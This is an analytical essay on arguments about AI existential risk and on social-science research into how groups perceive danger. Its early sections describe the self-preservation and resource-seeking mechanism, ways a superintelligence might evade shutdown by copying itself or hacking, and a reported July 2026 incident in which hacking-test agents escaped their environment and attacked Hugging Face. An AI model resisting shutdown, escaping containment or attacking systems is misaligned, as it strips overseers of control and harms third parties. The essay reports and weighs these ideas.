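Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the usual mechanism. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do. Whatever goal it ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources would help it reach that goal, so a capable system would tend to do both. If it were also far more intelligent than people, they might be unable to correct it. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.)

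Richard Seymour disputes this mechanism in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers talk about a model's goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, and pessimists then treat these imagined goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a better objection than Jones's because it identifies a step that could be wrong. But the mechanism may not require goals in Seymour's sense. A chess program protects its queen without any desire to win, because a player who loses the queen usually loses the game.

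There is now some evidence that language models behave like this on long tasks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment, coordinated with each other and attacked the website Hugging Face, apparently while trying to do well on the test. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) objects to words like "agents" and "messages", which make software sound human. The programs did what their designers had tried to prevent, whichever words are used to describe them. The incident supports one step of the scenario, but it provides little evidence about whether such a system could defeat humanity.

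Optimists also speculate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the two sides disagreed mostly about causes and about what will happen, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and optimist, relied on a forecast that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will work like spam filters. Nobody has observed this either, so anyone who dismisses Coxon merely for lacking direct evidence would have to dismiss LeCun too.

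#### Too many steps

Someone can find every part of a scenario plausible and still think the whole improbable. Suppose a catastrophe requires that somebody builds AI able to seize power, that ordinary training leaves it with dangerous goals, that better methods don't fix this, that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and that it can overpower humanity. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is

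0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

So a person who thinks each step is likely should still bet against the catastrophe. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used these five steps in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His probabilities were 90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 2.6 per cent. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates treated the probability of each step as uncertain and reached about 1.6 per cent.

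The multiplication is correct, but it is easy to multiply the wrong numbers. Max Harms replied to the review with three objections that Yudkowsky had first raised years earlier. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is closely associated with Yudkowsky.

One is that people don't revise their later estimates enough. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each step has a 95 per cent chance, and a 25 per cent chance that it is easy to control, in which case each step has a 35 per cent chance. Taken alone, each step still has an 80 per cent chance, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance of all five is now

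0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58.

The total rises from 33 to 58 per cent because the steps share a cause. If the first four had happened, we would have learned that AI is probably hard to control, so we should give the fifth about 95 per cent. A forecaster who gives it only 80 per cent is ignoring that evidence.

Harms also points out that other routes may lead to the same outcome. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of a catastrophe through deliberate misuse of AI at 8 per cent, separately from his five steps. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.974 × 0.92), or about 10 per cent, which is four times the 2.6 per cent for the five steps alone.

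The third objection is that people like to give moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make anything look improbable. Harms shows this by applying the same argument to survival. To survive a hundred years with superintelligence, humanity has to survive each year. If someone gives each year a modest-sounding 99 per cent chance of survival, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37 per cent. Whoever chooses which outcome to break into steps therefore has a lot of influence over which outcome looks unlikely.

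Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated some of this. He said that he made each estimate assuming the earlier steps had happened, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He is right that breaking a scenario into steps isn't a fallacy. It is a good way to test someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom, since they must be nearly certain of every necessary step. It is much less useful for dismissing the danger, because even 1.6 per cent is well above the 0.1 per cent at which the $10 billion precaution in the earlier example became worth buying. Bentham's Bulldog considers 2.6 per cent appallingly high and encourages his readers to work on alignment.

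#### Time to intervene later

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker said of an all-powerful malevolent computer, "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues call this reasoning the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to the argument, a superintelligence could threaten everyone only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and failed to switch it off. Its conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each point.

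People may not intervene even when they can. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are particularly weak, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as something far better than people at nearly everything. An AI that fits the definition may well be unstoppable, but the first dangerous AI may not fit it. The definition also doesn't rebut LeCun's expectation that AI will develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way.

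To use the earliest checkpoint, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then all agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, noting that new abilities often surprise developers and that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and OpenAI then restricted a security tool of its own (both described in Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*). So companies do sometimes hold back, although limiting who may use a model is a much smaller sacrifice than not building it.

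The Hugging Face attack gives some support to each side. People noticed the breach and the website contained it, but only after the barriers around the test had failed. The argument that people will notice and intervene is strongest if AI systems become dangerous slowly and show signs of danger while they are still weak. Even then, it is a reason to start preparing the tests, off switches and agreements that an intervention would need, rather than a reason to wait.

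#### Human failings as the real danger

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice or poor regulation. Since we have good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, the argument goes, we needn't spend much on studying how a superintelligence might take over.

They find the last step unsupported, since people could work on both problems and might have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings matter. They also doubt the first premise, because several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. A defender could call their lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every technological accident is due to human failings, and the premise doesn't help us decide what to do. Even if every air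 crash is somebody's fault, investigators still need to understand metal fatigue. The argument is a good one for regulating how people use AI, but it hardly counts against studying the more extreme scenarios.

### The argument that doom distracts

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms, misinformation and loss of privacy. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, such talk does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, letting companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leading politicians to legislate for the future.

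Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. Although investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. Politicians continued to address present harms. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks. Public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady, judging by Google searches, and organisations working on it kept receiving grants.

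This evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and is fairly thin. Interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, so the claim was worth testing in an experiment. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms may want companies to remove biased material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little.

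Calo gives the best answer to why we can't attend to both present harms and extinction risk. He says we can in theory, but money and attention are limited in practice. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which many AI scientists and executives signed, called for reducing that risk to be a global *priority*, which means putting other problems behind it. Calo also suspects that companies find a distant danger cheaper to deal with, since they can respond with workshops and vague papers instead of fixing their products.

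But the Distraction Argument is about priorities, so it depends on how large the dangers are. If the chance of extinction this decade were 10 per cent, present harms would be the distraction. Calo has already judged the risk of extinction to be low, and he needs his other arguments to show that it is. Without them, the Distraction Argument is at most a reason to watch how companies and governments use a warning.

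### Arguments about the people who warn

Some critics call warnings of doom a sales technique, because a company gains if investors and customers think its product is immensely powerful, and an extinction warning makes AI sound that way. They usually conclude that we can ignore the warnings. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, which made people more curious about its work, then released it without any disaster. Lee Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

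In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings about AI's risks help to sell it, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. His version of the argument is the hardest to answer because he accepts that the risks may be real and that the people who warn of them may not intend to advertise anything. Seymour and Calo also believe that most of these people are sincere.

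There are two common replies to the charge that warnings about AI are self-serving. The first is made in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, which says that many of the scientists who warn have nothing to gain, and that the companies were almost silent about the risks until May 2023. The point about scientists is a good one. The point about companies is doubtful, given what OpenAI had said about GPT-2 and what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said about the worst case, which he called "lights out for all of us." The other reply is that fear is bad for business. In March 2026, 57 per cent of respondents to an NBC poll said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Fast Company raises the possibility that the companies' own warnings contributed to the public's negative view. But a warning that repels the public could still attract investors.

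Serazio's version is probably right about some warnings, and it is compatible with everything Coxon claims. A painkiller that a drug company advertises as strong may also be strong enough to kill. Even if a warning sells, a critic needs evidence about AI to show that the warning is false.

Others compare the pessimists to a religious movement. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that AI doomism was becoming hard to tell apart from "an apocalyptic religion", with prophecies about an all-powerful being that doesn't exist. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who quotes him in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, adds that the movement asks for money and has a chosen few who claim that only they can save us. The implied argument is that apocalyptic movements have always been wrong, so this one will be too.

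PauseAI rejects the comparison with religion because the people who warn about AI have no single leader, rituals or dogma. This reply is weak, since many religions lack a single leader, and much depends on how closely a group must resemble a religion for the comparison to hold. It is more useful to ask whether the group's members protect their belief from evidence. PauseAI does so to some extent when it explains disbelief as fear and denial, because every doubter then seems to confirm the theory. Bentham's Bulldog and Harms, by contrast, argue over five separate probabilities that either of them could revise. The comparison with religion also applies to optimists. Seymour calls the doom scenario the dark counterpart of the "singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond human understanding, and Altman has promised "universal extreme wealth for everybody". Because the comparison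 fits both predictions, it doesn't help decide which outcome to expect.

### Arguments about the people who reassure

The simplest argument against optimists is that their reassurances should be disregarded because people who build AI for a living would lose financially by admitting that it is dangerous. LeCun, for example, worked for Meta when he compared the pessimists to a religion. There is good precedent for this suspicion. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products.

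Distrusting reassurances because companies profit from calm fits badly with the marketing argument, that we should distrust warnings because companies profit from fear. Both may be true of different companies, or of the same company speaking to investors and to regulators. But someone who uses whichever argument suits them can explain away anything anyone in the industry says. LeCun's salary doesn't make his prediction about AI assistants any more or less likely to come true. A critic would do better to ask what happens if the manipulative AI belongs to the firm that supplies the assistant.

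PauseAI attributes optimism to normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate danger and carry on as usual. It says that about 80 per cent of people show signs of this bias in disasters. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and around 1,000 people took time to shut down their computers or finish other office tasks.

These examples all come from real disasters, in which staying put was a mistake. People also carry on working through false alarms, and are right to. Showing that the habit generally leads people astray would require counting both kinds of case. Even if the bias is common, a particular optimist may not have it. PauseAI has better evidence from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said he had long avoided thinking about the danger because it is hard to accept that your life's work might harm humanity. He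 knows his own mind better than a campaigner knows an opponent's, but his account explains only why he came to the question late.

Pessimists often add that the optimists haven't read the arguments. This can be a fair complaint, since someone who dismisses a field without knowing its main claims is poorly informed, and surveys have asked AI experts how familiar they are with safety research. But people who find an argument silly tend to stop reading, so those who have read the most will include many who found it persuasive at the start. Reading widely might not correct this, because Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any rigorous academic work on the sceptical side, where most arguments appeared in interviews and opinion pieces. The complaint becomes useful when critics state the particular argument they think someone like LeCun has overlooked, since it then no longer matters what he has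 read.

### When a motive counts as evidence

A speaker's motive matters when we have to take their word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and then an engineer with nothing to gain warns you about it. You think there is a 90 per cent chance that she would warn you if the danger were real and a 10 per cent chance that she would if it weren't. Her warning is nine times as likely if the danger is real, so your estimate should rise from 10 to 50 per cent. Now suppose the warning comes instead from an executive whose company profits from alarm. He too would warn you 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, so your estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent.

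If you put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and an executive would warn of it whatever the facts, his warning is not evidence and your estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Lowering it because of his motive would be the genetic fallacy. Raising it because someone who profits from calm offers reassurance would be the same mistake. At worst, the reassurance should leave your estimate unchanged.

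Hubinger's 10 per cent figure is mostly testimony of this kind, so it is reasonable to ask about his motives and record. The same is true of part of Harms's case. He says that he and Yudkowsky are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none, which a reader can't check. But anyone can check the arithmetic in his example with the hundred years.

Many arguments contain both reasoning that readers can check for themselves and claims that they have to take on trust. Readers can decide whether the conclusion of the Human Frailty argument follows from its premises, and Uuk's job at the Future of Life Institute has no bearing on that. But when Swoboda and colleagues report that there is no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, readers have to trust that they looked properly. An author's employer is worth knowing for a claim like this, and the remedy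 for possible bias is for someone with a different employer to look as well.

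## Social explanations for which dangers a group attends to

Most people take their view of a catastrophe scenario from others. Social scientists have explained how groups come to share such views by looking at people's values and professions, the colleagues they copy, and the institutions that pass on warnings.

### Values

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear the dangers that suit their idea of a good society. Danger is a reason to restrict an activity and blame the people who do it, so groups tend to see danger in what they already dislike. The theory sorts ways of life by "group", which is how far people depend on each other rather than fend for themselves, and "grid", which is how far rank, sex or office decides what each person may do. Egalitarians with a strong sense of solidarity blame industry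 for inequality, so they readily believe that it also damages the environment. Individualists admire commerce and doubt such claims, because accepting them would lead to regulation. Hierarchists also doubt them, because they imply that the people in charge are incompetent.

In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a psychological explanation for how a belief's usefulness to a group could cause any one member to hold it. People who disagree with their friends about a fact that matters to the group may lose their friends' esteem, so they unconsciously fit their beliefs to the group's. They then accept evidence that supports those beliefs and find fault with the rest. Kahan calls this cultural cognition.

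His team's best-known test was an experiment on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms, published in 2009. About 80 per cent of the 1,850 Americans in the sample had heard little or nothing about it. The researchers gave some of them a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits and the others no information. Among those given no information, about 61 per cent of hierarchical individualists and the same share of egalitarian communitarians (people who value equality and solidarity) thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the account, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians thought so, which means the same information moved the two groups in opposite directions. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model rather than raw counts.

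Polls had shown that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and many commentators expected public support to grow with knowledge. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, these commentators had confused cause and effect, because people with pro-technology values were more likely to have learned about nanotechnology already. Kahan adds that people familiar with nanotechnology also saw little risk in nuclear power, mad cow disease and private guns, views that could hardly have come from reading about nanotechnology.

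A further experiment attributed the arguments to fictional experts. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that people tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When people saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, their views converged. So a warning may fail because the person giving it seems not to share the audience's values, and may do better if people with very different politics give it together.

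The main objection is that values explain only a small part of what people fear. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, reviewed mostly European studies in which worldviews accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance in people's answers. He then gave the original American questionnaire to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Worldviews explained 9.3 per cent of the variance in their concerns about society but only 3.4 per cent in their ratings of particular risks. General trust, mood and a tendency to rate everything as risky together explained 48 per cent of the variance in risk ratings, and adding worldviews raised this by less than one percentage point. Sjöberg concluded that the theory is probably wrong.

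Kahan replies that the older questionnaires measured worldviews badly, and that the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The criticism is fair, but when Sjöberg corrected for the scales' unreliability, the share of variance that worldviews explained rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. A later meta-analysis, *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*, pooled 15,660 respondents and found a correlation of 0.25 between egalitarianism and seeing environmental risks, which is about 6 per cent of the variance (0.25 squared). Hierarchy and individualism each explain about 3 per cent.

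Kahan's large effect and Sjöberg's small one are compatible, because Kahan's percentages compare people with opposite combinations of values, and most people hold less extreme values. Sjöberg complained that comparing extreme groups can make almost any effect look impressive. But if campaigners and commentators tend to come from the extremes, values could matter much more in public argument than in a survey of the whole population.

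Some evidence covers attitudes to AI, though not to AI catastrophe. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 graduate students of computing about uses such as policing, medicine and weapons. Among the adults, individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and unease about technology in general all helped to predict attitudes to AI. The students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, even though they were more egalitarian and less individualistic, which on Douglas and Wildavsky's account should have made them warier. They were also less uneasy about technology, and most of them worked in computing, so for this group occupation may well matter more than politics.

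People's values influence which dangers they fear, not how fearful they are in general. Kahan describes a Marlboro Man type of cowboy who shrugs off climate change but thinks sexual nonconformity will end in disaster. After a school shooting, some people see guns as more dangerous than before, while others see more danger in disarming law-abiding citizens. Kahan and Rejeski conclude that cultural conflict makes it easier to mislead the public both into buying harmful technologies and into blocking harmless ones.

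### Copying and silence

People who share no values can still converge on a mistake by learning from each other. Economists call one form of this an information cascade. It begins when earlier people's choices are strong enough evidence that it makes sense for the next person to copy them, whatever that person's own evidence suggests.

Suppose that a panel of experts must say in turn whether a danger is real. At the start, the chances are even. Each expert has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the danger is real, there is a 30 per cent chance that the first expert's evidence misleads her and she dismisses it. The chance that the second expert's evidence misleads him as well is

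0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Suppose the third expert's evidence correctly indicates danger. She infers from the two dismissals that both of her colleagues saw evidence of safety. One of those pieces of evidence cancels hers and the other remains, so she should put the chance of danger at 30 per cent and dismiss it too. The fourth expert learns nothing from her verdict, because she would have dismissed the danger whatever her own evidence was. The fourth and all later experts are therefore in the same position as the third. In 9 per cent of cases, everyone dismisses a real danger because the first two experts happened to see misleading evidence.

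If the first two experts disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first, so a mistaken cascade can also begin later. Counting these cases, the panel is wrong 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent, of the time. This assumes that an expert whose evidence exactly balances the earlier verdicts follows her own evidence. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) instead assume that she tosses a coin. The first two experts then both dismiss the danger 19.5 per cent of the time, and the panel is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, only slightly better than asking one expert. But if 25 experts voted secretly, the majority would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

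The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the danger is imaginary but the first two experts both see signs of it, everyone after them will raise the alarm.

A community can't become surer merely because more people join a cascade, since a hundred dismissals may rest on the evidence of two people. Relying on so little evidence also makes cascades fragile. If someone publishes one new piece of evidence as good as any one expert's, the next expert may return to her own judgment, and the consensus can collapse or reverse.

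Prestige makes the problem worse. Suppose everyone knows that the first expert is right 71 per cent of the time and each of the others 70 per cent. The others should all defer to her at once, and the panel will be wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 16. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the influence of the most respected. Overconfident people can also help, because they act on their own evidence when more modest people would copy, so others can learn from their actions.

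Cascades seem to happen in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that patients have refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and that professional traders in Chicago followed other people's mistaken choices against their own information. In a laboratory experiment by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, volunteers took turns guessing which of two urns an experimenter was drawing balls from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

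But the model omits several things that make cascades less likely. Georg Weizsäcker pooled many such experiments in 2010 and found that people follow others less often than they should, relying too much on their own evidence. Scientists also give reasons for their verdicts, and if everyone can see the underlying evidence, the group eventually reaches the right answer. Cascades also disappear if people's choices reflect small differences in their evidence. For example, an estimate of "8 per cent" rather than "5 per cent" reveals a difference that a plain "no" would hide. Cascades are therefore most likely where people see only yes-or-no decisions, such as who signed a letter or which proposals a funder rejected.

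People in a cascade sincerely change their minds, whereas people in pluralistic ignorance keep their private opinion but wrongly think that most others disagree. They therefore stay quiet, and their silence misleads everyone else. This may be why people in the smoke experiment described earlier stayed put when others did. Each person may have tried to look calm while checking how worried the others were, and mistaken the others' calm for a lack of concern.

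Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber measured such a misperception in a 2022 survey of more than 6,000 Americans. Between 66 and 80 per cent supported various major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent did. Some respondents may have overstated their own support to please the researchers, though this would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. A more serious limitation is that the survey does not show that misjudging each other keeps people quiet.

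A group can also act on a false alarm because its members keep their doubts to themselves. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, President Gerald Ford asked a room of experts whether anyone opposed vaccinating the whole country. Nobody spoke, and nobody accepted his offer to hear doubts in private. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the decision for the government, found that the scientific advisers had more doubts than their show of agreement suggested. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. Even a low probability of a pandemic might have justified the programme, but Ford needed the experts to tell him that probability so he could judge.

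### Professional norms and incentives

Scientists may also keep quiet because they know what their colleagues would think of them. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the way scientists mark off non-science. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn concluded that the boundary of science moves depending on whom scientists want to keep out and what they stand to gain.

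Another of his examples is phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. Scientists in Edinburgh used their control of posts and meetings to exclude its leading advocate, George Combe. Phrenology was false, so boundary work protected the public from error. But it can also shut out a sound warning, because scientists can refuse a colleague a platform without first showing that he is wrong. Nanotechnologists used boundary work to exclude the "grey goo" scenario of self-replicating machines, a case discussed later. The concept is weak because it can be made to fit nearly every exclusion after the fact. To show that reputation rather than evidence kept a claim out, a historian has to find that scientists treated equally well-supported claims differently.

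Climate science offers a better test, because researchers can compare scientists' predictions with what happened. In 2007 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, argued that "scientific reticence" was hiding the danger of a large rise in sea level. He thought that scientists worry more about being blamed for raising a false alarm, which happens quickly, than about being blamed for staying silent, which happens decades later if at all. He recalled a car industry lawyer asking him to name a glaciologist who agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He could not immediately name one, although several had seemed deeply worried in private. If he read them correctly, this was pluralistic ignorance among experts.

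Hansen also had a personal reason to think that scientists who raise alarms can lose funding. He wrote that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after the group published a paper on global warming in 1981. This is his own account, and the department may have had other reasons.

In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed comparisons between observations and earlier climate projections, especially those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments. They found some overestimates, but underestimates were more common. Sea level, for example, had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been under 2 millimetres. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it partly to scientific norms of restraint,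 objectivity and scepticism. Scientists who follow these norms demand stronger evidence for surprising claims, which in climate science are often alarming.

In 2021, Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different amounts of warming and compared the counts with the probability of each amount. Warming of 1.5 and 2 degrees appeared far more often than its probability would suggest, while warming of 3 degrees or more appeared far less often, even though it was more likely and would do more harm. Timidity is one possible reason, but governments had also adopted 1.5 and 2 degrees as targets and asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5, so scientists were partly answering governments' questions.

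Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie see the opposite bias. They argued in 2022 that studies of climate impacts rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, in which warming can pass 4 degrees by 2100. Both findings could be true, since Jehn's team counted mentions of temperatures, while these critics were concerned with the emissions researchers assume in their models. Scientists have also predicted average temperature quite well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found 10 consistent with what happened, or 14 after correcting for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences. This suggests that any understatement mostly concerns things scientists understand less well, such as ice sheets.

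Projections of sea level rise have moved towards Hansen's own warning but are still well below it. He suggested that the sea could rise by about 5 metres this century if the loss of ice doubled every decade. In 2007 the IPCC projected between 18 and 59 centimetres, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets. By 2021 the IPCC's likely range for very high emissions reached about one metre by 2100, and it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. The estimates increased, as one would expect if earlier scientists had been too cautious.

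The same profession has raised false alarms. In 2007, the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it admitted in 2010 was poorly founded. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might soon open over the Arctic. Warmer weather prevented it that year, and critics accused the agency of frightening people to protect its budget. Brysse and her colleagues include Arctic ozone among their examples of caution, and the 1992 episode shows why scientists might hesitate to issue another warning.

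The errors a profession favours depend on what it rewards. If a field gets grants for showing that a danger is serious, its members have a reason to exaggerate. Newcomers who doubt the danger may work on something else, which makes the field look more unanimous than if they had stayed. AI safety has dedicated funders, and ethnographers have described how career advice and prize competitions help to sustain its community. Researchers at AI companies may have the opposite incentive if their employer wants to release a product. Measuring how much these incentives matter would require following people who change jobs to see whether their estimates change too. Kahan proposes a similar experiment for worldviews, moving people at random between workplaces such as universities and trading floors, but he knew of nobody who had tried it.

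### Amplification by media and institutions

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues published a framework called the social amplification of risk, which describes how a warning changes as it spreads. They compared society to a chain of radio stations. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each receive a signal about a danger, select part of it, interpret it and pass it on. Each can strengthen the signal, for example by repeating it or adding a dramatic comparison, or weaken it by leaving things out. People's responses to the signal they receive have consequences such as lost sales, lawsuits and new laws, which can spread to places and industries that had nothing to do with the original event.

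A radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia is a strong example of public fear spreading well beyond the people in danger. In September 1987, scrap collectors took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and broke open its capsule of caesium. Four people soon died, and doctors found contamination in 249. But about 112,000 people queued for radiation checks, hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away guests from the region, and buyers refused its shirts and farm produce. The caesium was a real danger to the people who handled it, but the buyers were reacting to a false alarm.

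Social processes can also reduce the attention a danger gets. Kasperson and his colleagues pointed to radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, yet it gets little attention because there is no company to sue for releasing it and no accident to film.

Officials can also deliberately play down a warning. In 1990 Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe despite mad cow disease. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and nearly 180 people in Britain have since died of it. Public confidence in beef then collapsed, and the earlier reassurances probably made the collapse worse.

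In 1992, Ortwin Renn and colleagues published the broadest early test, which compared the physical harm from 128 hazardous events in the United States with each event's press coverage, perceived risk, and political and economic effects. The number of people exposed to a hazard influenced public reactions more than the number it killed or injured. This can be rational, because an accident that exposes thousands but harms nobody may reveal that a safety system doesn't work. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody but was informative in the same way.

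Critics of the framework, including the anthropologist Steve Rayner, objected to the comparison with radio. An engineer can measure how much an amplifier distorts a signal because she knows what went in, but researchers can't tell whether the media have exaggerated a risk unless they already know how large it is. Kasperson's framework also allows for both stronger and weaker signals, so almost any public reaction fits it. Researchers can test only more specific claims, such as the one about exposure. The framework works best for dangers like radon and caesium, where doctors can count or estimate the victims. There is no such count for AI extinction, so people who put the risk at one in a million and people who put it at 10 per cent will disagree about whether the same newspaper coverage exaggerates the danger or neglects it.

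## Experiments on how people react to good and bad forecasts

Someone who reads a warning has to decide whether to believe it, whether to repeat it, and what to think of the person who gave it. Psychologists have tested these reactions separately, mostly on students and online volunteers. In some experiments people favour whoever brings bad news, while in others they prefer cheerful people and recommend optimism.

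### Credit for mentioning a danger

In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (2015), Boyer and Parren showed Americans pairs of short texts about the same product, supposedly by two different people. The texts gave the same information in slightly different words, except that one included a sentence about a danger. In the descriptions of an Amazon trek, for example, one writer mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds. Readers then said which writer was more competent, or answered "don't know".

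After removing people who had finished too quickly to have read the texts, Boyer and Parren had 111 participants. Of these, 73 per cent chose the writer who mentioned the leeches and 22 per cent chose the other. The split was 69 to 26 for installing a computer program and 56 to 41 for cooking a wildebeest stew. Boyer and Parren tested these results against one in three, the rate expected if people picked at random among three answers. But hardly anyone answered "don't know", so one in two is a fairer comparison. By that standard, only the stew result could plausibly be chance.

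In a second experiment, with 129 people, one writer mentioned the leeches and the other mentioned a drawback that wasn't dangerous, such as the region's poverty. About 71 per cent still preferred the writer who mentioned the leeches, so people weren't simply rewarding negative remarks. In a third experiment, the preference disappeared for texts about a seaside resort and a brand of nappies. Earlier volunteers had seen little difference in danger between the two versions of these texts.

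In the fourth experiment, mentioning a danger raised a text's rating only when readers could compare it with a text that left the danger out. The 69 participants read the texts one after the other and rated how useful each was, out of seven. Texts that people read first scored 5.4 on average if they mentioned a danger and 5.5 if they didn't. A pessimist may therefore gain credit for competence in a debate with an optimist but not when speaking alone. In the fifth experiment, 68 people again found the writer who mentioned a danger more competent, but less pleasant.

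The dangers in these texts were small, such as a damaged hard disk or a bitter stew. Boyer and Parren avoided more dramatic ones because many participants would have dismissed them. They guess that the effect would be at least as strong for serious threats, provided people believe them. With AI, people disagree about whether to believe the threat.

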